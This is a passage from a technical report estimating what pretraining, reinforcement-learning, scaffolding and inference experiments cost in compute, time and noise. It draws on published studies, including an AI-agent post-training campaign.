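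Epoch AI objects that extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP, as its own discussion does, means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. The relationship between gain and scale might change over that range. Even if it doesn't, a small error in the slope greatly changes the projected gain. If the advantage keeps growing 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, a 26-fold gain becomes about 3,200-fold after five such increases. If the slope is a quarter shallower, it becomes about 950-fold.

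Tuning is another source of doubt. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. If their larger LSTMs were tuned less well than the smaller ones, the Transformer's advantage would seem to grow faster than it does, just as Muon's advantage may have seemed to shrink. Still, their slope for Transformers agrees with an independent study, and other researchers have found that Transformers also scale more steeply than LSTMs in speech modelling. The advantage therefore probably grows with scale, but its size at 10²² FLOP is much less certain.

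Most improvements seem to depend less on scale. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four later changes, including the type of activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) and the way the model represents word order. Its scaling curve had nearly the same exponent as the modern version's. This suggests the changes give about the same multiplier at every size, so a small test should measure them reasonably well.

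However, small tests of separate changes do not show how much the changes help together. If the individual gains had multiplied, a modern Transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at the small scale of these tests, but it measured only 7.9 times as efficient. A team that adopts several changes at once also has to test them together.

### Whether the best ideas need the most compute

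Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the most valuable advances need large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Compute-independent advances already help small models, while compute-dependent ones help substantially only at large scale and do little for small models, or even harm them. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances, mainly the Transformer and designs derived from it, account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. If this is right, a lab without much compute would tend to miss the ideas that matter most, and faster automated research would depend on having more chips.

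In the preprint *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Josephson's team tested the distinction by adding several known advances to a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent advances together gave a 3.5-fold gain. The compute-dependent advances "at best did nothing" and at worst made the model slightly less accurate. The team tested only one model size, so the experiments could not show that these advances become useful in larger models. For evidence of that, the team relied on the literature, including which designs appeared only in large models.

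The Transformer doesn't fit the claim well. Its advantage probably grows with scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of more than sixfold in models that trained for less than an hour on one chip. A researcher could have seen at that size that the Transformer was a major improvement, without knowing how much larger the gain would become.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had adopted. Roughly half could have been developed with the compute used to train GPT-2, or on hardware equivalent to eight H100s. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight GPUs. At the speed and price in the earlier examples, one H100 would do the same work in 28 hours for about $70.

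Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each idea, which leaves out failed attempts and most of the larger runs in which other teams later confirmed that the idea still worked. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the compute behind them has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Finally, the list contains only successes. If an idea looked useless in small models but would have worked in large ones, its inventors probably abandoned it, and no such list would include it.

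Multi-query attention, one of Josephson's examples, shows how the choice of measurement can make an idea look compute-dependent. It reduces the memory a model needs for attention, a saving that matters more in large models. Josephson's measure was the compute needed to reach a given training loss, by which multi-query attention gave no gain. But a researcher can calculate the memory saving for a large model without training one, then use small runs to check for any loss of quality. Confirming the idea may still require a large run, but the small runs would not be a reason to reject it.

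Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments are now close in size to the largest training runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than most outside researchers have. These experiments may be large enough to show which ideas will work.

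DeepSeek-V3 fits both positions. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips. The company had still developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. So a lab can find and adopt major improvements with much less compute than its largest competitors have, but DeepSeek still had millions of GPU-hours.

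The evidence supports a weaker claim than Josephson's. Researchers have found many important ideas, including the Transformer, with little compute, but they need much more to learn how much an idea helps a full-size model. Nobody knows how many valuable ideas show no benefit in small models, because hardly anyone has reason to test an idea in a large model after it failed in a small one.

### Which pretraining ideas are cheap to check

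Some changes make training faster without altering the result. FlashAttention, for example, calculates the same attention values but uses the chip's memory more efficiently. To check such a change, an engineer runs a few training steps with the old and new code, compares the outputs and measures the time, without having to train a model to the end. A quarter of the innovations on Barnett's list needed a negligible number of operations.

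Tests that take little computation can still need many chips at once. Testing ZeRO, a method for splitting training memory across many GPUs, took negligible computation but used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Two hours on 50 chips costs only $250, but a team with eight chips cannot run the test.

Testing a data filter takes more compute, but still fairly little, because runs at a single small size are enough to rank filters usefully. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 7 GPU-hours each. At that size, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent. In a grid of 49 combinations, adding the effect of the data to the effect of the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores.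 A team can therefore test a filter on its current recipe with a fair chance that the result will still hold when the recipe changes.

But the gain from a filter may not hold at a larger scale. A large model may learn something useful from text that would waste a small model's limited capacity. Strict filtering can also leave too little text. Suppose a filter keeps 1 trillion tokens out of 10 trillion. A small model that trains on 20 billion tokens never has to repeat any of the filtered text. A large model that trains on 15 trillion would go through the filtered text 15 times, but through the unfiltered text only one and a half times. The small test would not reveal the harm from this repetition unless the team also shrank the dataset so that the text repeated as often as in the full run.

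New architectures and optimizers are harder to check, since their multipliers may change with size and their hyperparameters need separate tuning. The ladder and confirmation runs described above take about 19,400 GPU-hours in total, or $48,000, before any tuning. The largest ladder runs take 42 hours on eight chips each. The confirmation runs, which depend on the ladder results, take another 33 hours on 256 chips for each version. The runs alone therefore take about three days, and queues, tuning and repeated tests could easily stretch this to several weeks.

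Changes that keep large runs stable may be the hardest to test. Patel and Han suggest that much model research has been valuable mainly because it made larger runs possible, for example by keeping weight updates from growing out of control. A small run that never becomes unstable can't show that such a change helps. A team can sometimes cause instability in a small run with an unusually high learning rate, but it can't be sure that this matches what would go wrong at full size.

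The pretraining ranges in the comparison table are rough estimates from the examples and studies above, using the same assumed chip speed.

| Kind of pretraining idea | Cost of a run | Cost of a decision | Turnaround | Noise | Distance from proxy to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact speedup | Under 1 to 100 GPU-hours | About the same | Hours, if enough chips are free | Small differences in timing | Short, if the test uses the same kind and number of chips |
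| Data filter | 10 to 300 GPU-hours | 200 to 6,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 days | About 0.004 to 0.008 in loss, up to 2 points on benchmarks | Often thousands-fold in compute; about 80% of choices correct across a 44-fold gap |
| Architecture or optimizer | 5 to 330 GPU-hours on the ladder, 8,000 or more for confirmation | 20,000 GPU-hours or more | 3 days to several weeks | The same, plus tuning errors that can imitate a twofold speedup | About 1,200-fold in compute from the top of the ladder, 50-fold after confirmation |

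## Testing a reinforcement-learning post-training idea

An RL experiment starts from an existing model, so the researcher pays only for the extra training, and some experiments are very cheap. But the model has to generate most of its own training data by attempting tasks, and to keep generating more as its weights change. The cost and turnaround of an experiment depend mainly on how long these attempts take.

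### What happens in one step

Suppose a developer is training a reasoning model on math problems with known answers. In each step, the model makes 8 attempts at each of 64 problems, or 512 rollouts in all. A program scores each final answer, for example 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The training software then updates the weights and copies them to the chips that generate the next batch.

A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others on the same problem:

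advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If 2 of the 8 attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the update pushes the model towards the correct attempts and away from the wrong ones. If all eight attempts get the same score, which often happens with hard problems, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of groups of 8 contain no correct attempt, compared with 44% of groups of 16.

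Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide the duration of a simple training run into four parts:

run time = number of steps × (rollouts + scoring + update + copying the weights)

An idea can make each training step faster or reduce the number of steps needed to reach a given score. Some ideas improve one but worsen the other, so a fair test measures the total cost of reaching a target score. Few papers do this. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compared, only 12 reported both faster rollouts and more learning from them.

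### Why rollouts take most of the time

Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, but rollouts can take longer than that ratio suggests. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory for each token. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and an H100 can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so one chip can't generate a single answer faster than about 210 tokens a second, however quickly it calculates. The chip can use each read of the weights for many answers at once, but each answer still has to wait for its own previous token.

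Gholipour and colleagues measured that rollouts took 49% of the average step, or 58% when the model wrote longer reasoning. Other studies they cite report 70%, 85% and more than 90%. *SRT* (2026) reports that rollouts took 65% of training time even for a small model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Much of this time goes to a few very long answers. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that half of the rollouts finished within 13 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 88 seconds. *DARTS* (2026) reports that even among answers to the same problem, the longest can be more than ten times the average length. If the update has to wait for the whole batch, most of the chips' capacity sits idle at the end of each step.

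Raising the limit on answer length can therefore make each training step much slower. For a 14-billion-parameter model, *TAILROLL* (2026) reports 976 seconds per step with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 3,135 seconds with about 16,000. Its method cuts these times by 21 to 22%, partly by moving unfinished rollouts between chips and partly by stopping some of them early. An engineer can measure the time saved in a few steps, but has to train for longer to find out whether stopping early harms learning.

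Group size matters because GRPO can't calculate any advantage until every attempt at a problem has a score. A larger group is more likely to contain a success, but also a very slow attempt. *Pacemaker* (2026) describes this problem in training on long tasks, where hundreds of unfinished attempts occupy the chips without completing the groups that the next update needs.

Tool use adds waiting time outside the model. A coding agent has to start an isolated copy of a project, run commands and wait for tests. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one extra second per rollout adds 278 worker-hours over a million rollouts. The wait is longer if the agent's task is machine learning, because a single action may be to train another model. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Tian and Yang (2026)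 propose penalizing each action for the time it takes, so that the agent learns to get more reward per hour.

Developers can avoid some of the idle time by running the stages in parallel, with some chips generating rollouts continuously while others update the weights. The updates then use rollouts from slightly older versions of the model, which can make training less stable if the delay grows too large.

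### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests a new scoring rule on an 8-billion-parameter model with eight H100s. The stages run one after another, and each step uses the 512 rollouts described above. The H100s can generate all the rollouts at once, each at 50 tokens a second. The average answer has 4,000 tokens and takes 80 seconds, but a few reach the 16,000-token limit and take 320 seconds.

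The update processes about 2 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, this is 9.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which takes 31 seconds at the chip speed in the earlier examples. Scoring takes another 10 seconds and copying the weights takes 9. The whole step takes 370 seconds, and rollouts account for 86% of it.

| Setup | Time per step | Time for 200 steps | Chip time | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
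| As described | 370 seconds | 21 hours | 164 GPU-hours | $411 |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 210 seconds | 12 hours | 93 GPU-hours | $233 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 490 seconds | 27 hours | 218 GPU-hours | $544 |
| 30 tool calls of 10 seconds each | 670 seconds | 37 hours | 298 GPU-hours | $744 |

Halving the length limit nearly halves the cost, but the model can no longer learn from solutions that need more than 8,000 tokens. Doubling the group size raises the cost by only a third, because the extra attempts can start as soon as shorter ones finish. The tool calls nearly double the cost by adding 300 seconds to every rollout, even though they add no calculation.

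The comparison also needs a run with the old scoring rule, and repeats of both. Six runs, three for each rule, take about 990 GPU-hours and cost $2,500. But with the 5-point noise that Verma saw in small RL runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs for each rule, which total about 5,300 GPU-hours and cost $13,200.

### How well early training predicts the rest

A researcher can save compute by stopping both runs early if the early results show which version will end up better. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) examined this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s, which are newer and faster than the H100. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 768 rollouts per step and a limit of about 14,000 tokens per answer. A typical run used 80 chips, 64 to generate rollouts and 16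 to update the weights. A thousand steps took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so each step took a little over a minute.

Every 100 steps, they measured the pass rate (the share of correct answers) on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the pass rate would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute needed to make half of the possible gain, from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. For the final recipe, ScaleRL, the fit gave a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a B of 1.92. According to this curve, the model makes 90% of its possible gain within 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% within 16,000.

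Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of several runs and continued the runs to 16,000, and the later results followed the curves closely. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run also predicted the second half well. The accuracy of the predictions depended on the form of the curve. A power law, the usual choice in pretraining, predicted from the same half that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

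This test is milder than it may seem because, by the fitted curve, the largest run had already made 93% of its possible gain at the halfway point. The prediction was therefore mainly about how the curve would flatten, and it extended only to twice the compute. A second test, on the larger Llama 4 Scout model, extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times the compute. Pretraining teams often have to extrapolate to hundreds or thousands of times the compute.

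Short tests can still lead researchers to pick the wrong version. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on answer length to about 32,000 tokens, the ceiling rose from 0.61 to 0.645, but the midpoint moved from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours. According to the fitted curves, after 4,000 GPU-hours the run with the shorter limit would have made about 70% of its possible gain, and the run with the longer limit only 12%. A researcher comparing scores at that point would reject the setting that eventually works better. Larger batches also slowed the start and raised the ceiling.

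Fitting curves instead of comparing scores helps with this, but it sets a minimum length for the test. Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours of most runs out of the fit because early results were erratic. They also needed enough later measurements to see the curve bend. Three repeats of the same run gave fitted ceilings that differed by up to 0.015 from the middle value, so they treated differences below 0.02 as noise.

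### Which choices raise the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first tested changes one at a time in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Two changes to the original recipe clearly raised the ceiling. One was a different loss, the formula that turns advantages into weight updates. The other was computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The programs that generate rollouts and those that train on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the extra precision reduces the difference.

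Most other choices mainly affected speed. These included how to average the loss over tokens and answers, how to scale the advantages, and whether to penalise long answers. Letting the rollout chips and training chips work continuously brought the model to about the same ceiling much faster. But removing problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time both made training more efficient and raised the ceiling somewhat.

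The effect of a change depended on the rest of the recipe. After combining the best choices, Khatri and colleagues undid them one by one in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached the same ceiling within the margin of error, even those with the old loss or the lower precision, though the model still learned faster with the new loss. So a change that fixes a serious problem in a weak recipe may add little to a strong one, and a researcher has to test it on the recipe the company will use.

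Model size also mattered. The 32-bit calculation made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the final recipe, but it helped Scout. Another loss, GSPO, had done nearly as well as the winner on the small model. Some GSPO runs suddenly collapsed, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint was enough to fix this on the small model, but repeated restarts did not help on Scout. Epoch AI cites the study as evidence that some RL improvements depend on scale. Results can also differ between model families, some of which have improved even when the rewards were misleading.

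Instability also limits short tests. The original recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the answers were cut off at the length limit, so extending the test would not have given a better estimate of the recipe's ceiling. The share of cut-off answers takes almost no effort to monitor, and Khatri and colleagues found that levels of 10 to 15% usually came before a breakdown.

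### What full reasoning runs have cost

Most published costs of full reasoning runs are historical. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from January 2025, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL on H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that comes to $250,000. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. A smaller project, ProRL, used 16,000 GPU-hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

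RL then became a much larger part of training. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for its first reasoning model, o1, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Companies have published little since then. Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate how quickly post-training methods are improving.

### Training on tasks that last for hours

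The most informative figures from 2026 concern agents that work on software projects for hours at a time. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba trained models to build entire software repositories from written descriptions. Each training update used 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks. With a 122-billion-parameter model, attempts averaged 1.93 hours, but the slowest of the 16 attempts at a task averaged 2.96 hours. Running 16 attempts per task instead of one therefore added about an hour to the wait.

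Alibaba's system moves GPUs from generating rollouts to training as the rollouts finish, and lets rollouts for later updates begin before the current update is complete. With it, 12 updates of the 122-billion-parameter model took 16.1 hours on 32 machines. If each machine has eight GPUs, the usual number, this is about 4,100 GPU-hours. At the same pace, 48 updates would take 64 hours and 16,500 GPU-hours, or $41,000.

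The company also trained Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The 48 updates took 75.4 hours on 192 machines and raised the score on a repository-building benchmark from 52.5% to 58.5%. With eight GPUs per machine, the run used about 116,000 GPU-hours, more than the entire RL training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It would cost $290,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. A system with fixed groups of chips for rollouts and training needed 134.6 hours for the same number of updates.

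Experiments on tasks like these can be slow even with smaller models. In *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each step of standard GRPO took 3.77 hours for a 27-billion-parameter model trained on long coding tasks, so a hundred steps would take almost 16 days. Long tasks also waste more rollouts, because one mistake can spoil hours of otherwise correct work, and a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal.

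Liu and colleagues reduced this waste by saving the computer's state after each turn. If the first attempts fail, the model reads the test results, chooses an earlier point in the work and continues from there with a different action. This cut the time per step to 2.28 hours, so a hundred steps would take 9.5 days. It also produced more successful attempts to learn from.

Standard GRPO raised the score on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard from 62.7% to 74.5%, but lowered the scores on DeepSWE from 37.2% to 33.6% and on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 39.3%. The new method improved all three. A researcher who had tested only on the first benchmark would have concluded that standard GRPO worked well. Testing only on short tasks would not have been enough either. Liu and colleagues report that earlier RL experiments with similar methods mostly used tasks of 8 to 25 steps and left longer ones unexplored.

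### A measured campaign: Athanor

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) published an unusually complete record of what post-training research costs. They asked four AI agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 5.5, to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. Each agent had a machine with eight GPUs. The agents could use public data but could not call or download any other model, and humans gave them no research advice.

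In 104 hours, the agents raised the average score on six development tasks from 15.9 to 67.3. They also raised it from 9.2 to 48.2 on a second set of tasks they did not know existed. These results matched Alibaba's own instruction-following version of the model, which scored 66.5 and 47.9. Two versions that Alibaba had trained for reasoning scored higher.

The campaign ran 500 jobs and used 3,086 GPU-hours, which cost about $10,800 at $3.49 an hour. Running the agents cost another $1,074, for a total of about $11,800. The score passed 50 after the first $1,100 and reached about 60 after $2,400. The last six points cost about $8,000.

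The agents spent 87% of their session time waiting for jobs and only 3.6% reasoning. Instant reasoning would have shortened the campaign by less than four hours. The median GRPO job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took 26 minutes, so an agent typically waited about two hours to find out whether an RL idea had worked. On eight GPUs, one such job and its evaluation used about 16 GPU-hours and cost $57.

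Jobs occupied the chips for 93% of the available time, and chips sat free waiting for instructions from their agent less than 1% of the time. But occupied chips were not always computing. In GRPO steps, they spent 155 GPU-hours almost idle while the longest rollouts finished. Evaluations took 22% of the available GPU time, which an estimate based only on training would miss.

One of the agents' ideas took little time and compute to test. Ten hours into the campaign, an agent noticed that its model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next token, as it did in most of the evaluations. Ordinary GRPO did not help, because during training the model chose its tokens with some randomness and rarely got stuck. The agent changed the code so that a quarter of the rollouts always used the most likely token. After 20 steps, the number of repetitive answers on a small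 test set had fallen from 86 to 18. The agent had this result five hours after the diagnosis, using at most 40 GPU-hours.

In a full evaluation after 40 steps, the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. But the agent had also changed the set of training problems, so the gain can't be attributed to the new rollouts alone. The fall in repetition is better evidence, because repetition is the fault the change was meant to fix. By comparison, showing that the change adds 5 points to the average score would take 32 runs, given the noise assumed earlier.

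Some useful ideas needed no training. The agents averaged the weights of models that different agents had trained, and also moved the averaged weights further from the original model's. These steps used almost no GPU time apart from the evaluations, and raised the best score from 61.7 to 65.5.

Because the campaign was a search for a good model, its record is weaker evidence about individual ideas. All four agents chose the same main source of training data within the first hour, and none compared it with another source while keeping everything else the same. Zhou and colleagues also ran only one campaign, with one small model, so the costs may be quite different elsewhere.

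### When a test is cheap

An RL test takes little time and compute when the model is small, the answers are short and a program can score them. PostTrainBench, which *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses to test AI agents, allows one GPU and ten hours for post-training a small model. A large effect may show up within a few dozen steps, especially if the researcher can count a specific fault such as repetition. Detecting a small improvement takes many repeated runs, even on a small model.

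Finding out where a long run will level off takes a similar amount of compute to pretraining research. Testing two versions at 16,000 GPU-hours each takes 32,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 19,400 for the pretraining ladder and confirmation runs described earlier. Tasks that last for hours can require even more compute. If no program can judge the work, scoring also requires people or another model. Alibaba used a separate Qwen model to help grade the repositories.

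The rows below replace the single row for reinforcement learning in the comparison table. The figures for long reasoning runs are in GB200 hours, so the same work would take more hours on H100s. The figures for long tasks assume eight GPUs per machine.

| Kind of RL test | Cost of a run | Cost of a decision | Turnaround | Noise | Distance from proxy to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, short answers, automatic scoring | 10 to 160 GPU-hours | About 40 GPU-hours for a large effect, 5,000 for a gain of 5 points | 2 hours to 1 day | About 5 points between small runs | Often a much larger model and a longer run |
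| Long reasoning run, 8 billion parameters | 3,500 to 16,000 GPU-hours | 7,000 to 32,000 GPU-hours without repeats | 2 to 8 days on 80 chips | About 0.02 in the ceiling | Two- to threefold in compute within a run; larger models may behave differently |
| Tasks lasting for hours | 16,500 to 116,000 GPU-hours for 48 updates | At least twice as much | 3 days to more than 2 weeks | Few published repeats | Short if the test uses the real model and tasks; uncertain from shorter tasks |

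## Testing changes that need no training: scaffolding and inference

A developer can test a new planning step in a coding agent without training a model, by running the agent on a set of tasks with and without the step and comparing the scores. An engineer who rewrites the code that runs the model also has nothing to train, and can time the old and new versions. Both tests can finish within hours. The agent's score is noisier, because an agent often solves a task on one attempt and fails it on the next, while repeated timings of the same code usually agree to within about 1%.

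### What it costs to evaluate an agent

Agents are expensive to evaluate because they take many steps per task, and the model processes a growing history of earlier steps. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

The cost varies widely between benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports the median cost of one pass, meaning one attempt at every task. It was $22 for 50 customer-service tasks, $276 for 300 web-browsing tasks, and $163 for 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. The SWE-bench Verified median works out to $3.26 per task, with agents ranging from 8 cents to $32. At the median price, a pass over all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cost $1,630.

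Evaluating the strongest models remains expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, whose bug reports include images, cost more than $1,000 for each of two frontier models and more than $2,200 for a third.

### How many passes a two-point gain needs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models with two kinds of scaffolding on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of 12 configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst scores from the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

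This happened even when the model always chose its most likely next token, because small rounding differences on the chip can change which token is most likely. In one case, two attempts at the same bug were identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One attempt then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

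The median standard deviation between passes was 1.5 points. The earlier formula for seeds also works for passes, so detecting a 2-point gain takes 15.7 × (1.5 ÷ 2)² ≈ 9 passes for each version. The table gives the total for both versions, assuming the median price, 20 minutes per attempt and capacity for 250 attempts at once.

| Gain to detect | Passes per version | Total attempts | Cost | Time |
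|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 1 | 1,000 | $3,300 | 1.3 hours |
| 2 points | 9 | 9,000 | $29,000 | 12 hours |
| 1 point | 36 | 36,000 | $117,000 | 2 days |

Detecting a 2-point gain therefore costs more than half as much as the $48,000 pretraining ladder and confirmation runs described earlier. A company that runs its own model pays less, because these prices include the provider's profit. The choice of model affects the cost even more, since the same 9,000 attempts cost $720 at 8 cents each and $288,000 at $32 each.

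*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that these noise figures are not universal and advises teams to measure their own. The agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved about 16% to 64% of the tasks. An agent that solves nearly all the tasks should vary less from pass to pass, but a scaffolding change also has less room to improve it.

Using fewer tasks doesn't save money by itself. A pass over 50 tasks costs a tenth as much as a pass over 500, but its score is about three times as noisy, so the team needs about ten times as many passes to get the same precision. Choosing the tasks well can help. Ndzomga kept only tasks that earlier agents had solved 30 to 70% of the time, since tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails do little to distinguish agents. This cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70% and mostly preserved the ranking of agents. When the scaffolding was new, the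 best selection methods still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Many of those pairs were far apart in score, though, so the result doesn't show that the shorter test can separate two versions that differ by 2 points.

A test should also record how many tokens the agent uses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which calls scaffolding a "harness", cites a model that scored 52.1% on a benchmark with one scaffold and 57.8% with another. The lower-scoring version used 65 times as many input tokens.

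### Whether a scaffolding gain survives the next model

The compute equivalents given earlier suggest that changes to finished models have often brought gains large enough to detect in a single pass. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), who estimated those equivalents in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, also found that the changes were cheap to develop. Fine-tuning, when needed, usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

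Large gains are still possible, at least for small models that start with no scaffolding. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other AI models wrote scaffolding for GPT-5.4-mini, which raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 48.8% to 76.3%. All 57 attempts beat the unaided model. The best attempt also beat the larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffolding, on every benchmark.

A gain from scaffolding is worth less if it disappears when a better model comes out a few months later. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares published coding scores. Depending on the scaffolding, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The range narrowed partly because the newer models left fewer failures to fix. But the best scaffolding also removed a smaller share of the worst scaffolding's failures,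 16% compared with 30% for the older model. The comparison is rough because the newer group combines two models and includes fewer kinds of scaffolding.

*Beyond the Model* (2026) compares a very simple coding agent with more complex ones that use the same model. The advantage of complexity generally shrank as models improved, steadily across the Qwen models but unevenly in another series, perhaps because the weakest models could not make good use of the complex version. METR, a group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, reports a similar result in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding agents did no better with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 than METR's default scaffolds, one of which simply lets the model act, read the result and repeat.

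Whether the choice of scaffolding seems to matter less as models grow can depend on which kinds a study compares. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five kinds of scaffolding on small models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, one kind's score rose from 66% to 97% and another's rose from 17% to 89%, so the gap between them shrank from 49 points to about 8. But the gap between the best and worst of the five did not shrink, because one kind failed at every model size.

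Scaffolding can also carry over to other models of about the same period. *MemoHarness* (2026) describes an automated search that used GPT-5.3-Codex to find better scaffolding for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The scaffolding it found also helped all six other models tested, without a new search. The average gain across all seven models was 9.8 points. But *What Does a Harness Buy?*, which also covers seven models, found that no scaffolding was consistently best, and that which of two scaffoldings did better sometimes depended on the model.

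A team can therefore expect some gains to carry over to similar models, but should repeat the test when a much stronger one arrives. The team should also test whether removing old scaffolding makes the agent cheaper to run without making it worse.

### Testing a faster kernel

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as attention or matrix multiplication, on a chip. An engineer tests a new kernel, such as FlashAttention, by comparing its outputs and speed with those of the old version. The two versions do the same mathematics but may add numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding, so the test allows tiny differences in the outputs.

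These tests are quick because a single operation takes so little time. For a text of 32,768 tokens and 16 attention heads of size 128, attention in one layer takes

4 × 32,768² × 128 × 16 ≈ 8.8 × 10¹² FLOP

An Nvidia B200, a newer chip than the H100, can do this in about 5.5 milliseconds at 1,600 trillion operations a second. A thousand repeats take less than six seconds, though writing and compiling the new kernel takes longer.

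Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a test like this in *AVO* to let an AI agent improve attention kernels at Nvidia. The test scored a kernel zero if its outputs were wrong, and otherwise scored its speed. In seven days the agent explored more than 500 ideas, about one every 20 minutes, and saved 40 successive versions. The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's own expert-written version and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the latest public one. Chen and colleagues ran each measurement ten times, and in some settings the difference from the existing kernels was within the noise.

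A faster kernel speeds up only part of the model's work. If attention takes 30% of the time, making it 3.5% faster shortens the whole calculation by about 1%.

### Testing quantization and speculative decoding

Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, is approximate because rounding the weights slightly changes the outputs. An engineer can estimate the speedup before running anything. The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example shrinks from 16 to 8 gigabytes, so an H100's maximum speed for a single answer rises from about 210 to 420 tokens a second. Timing the real system then takes minutes.

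It is harder to tell whether the answers have got worse. A quick check is to compare the two versions' loss on the same text. For 10 million tokens, this takes about seven minutes per version on one H100, at the chip speed assumed earlier. Training seeds add no noise to the comparison, because both versions come from the same trained model.

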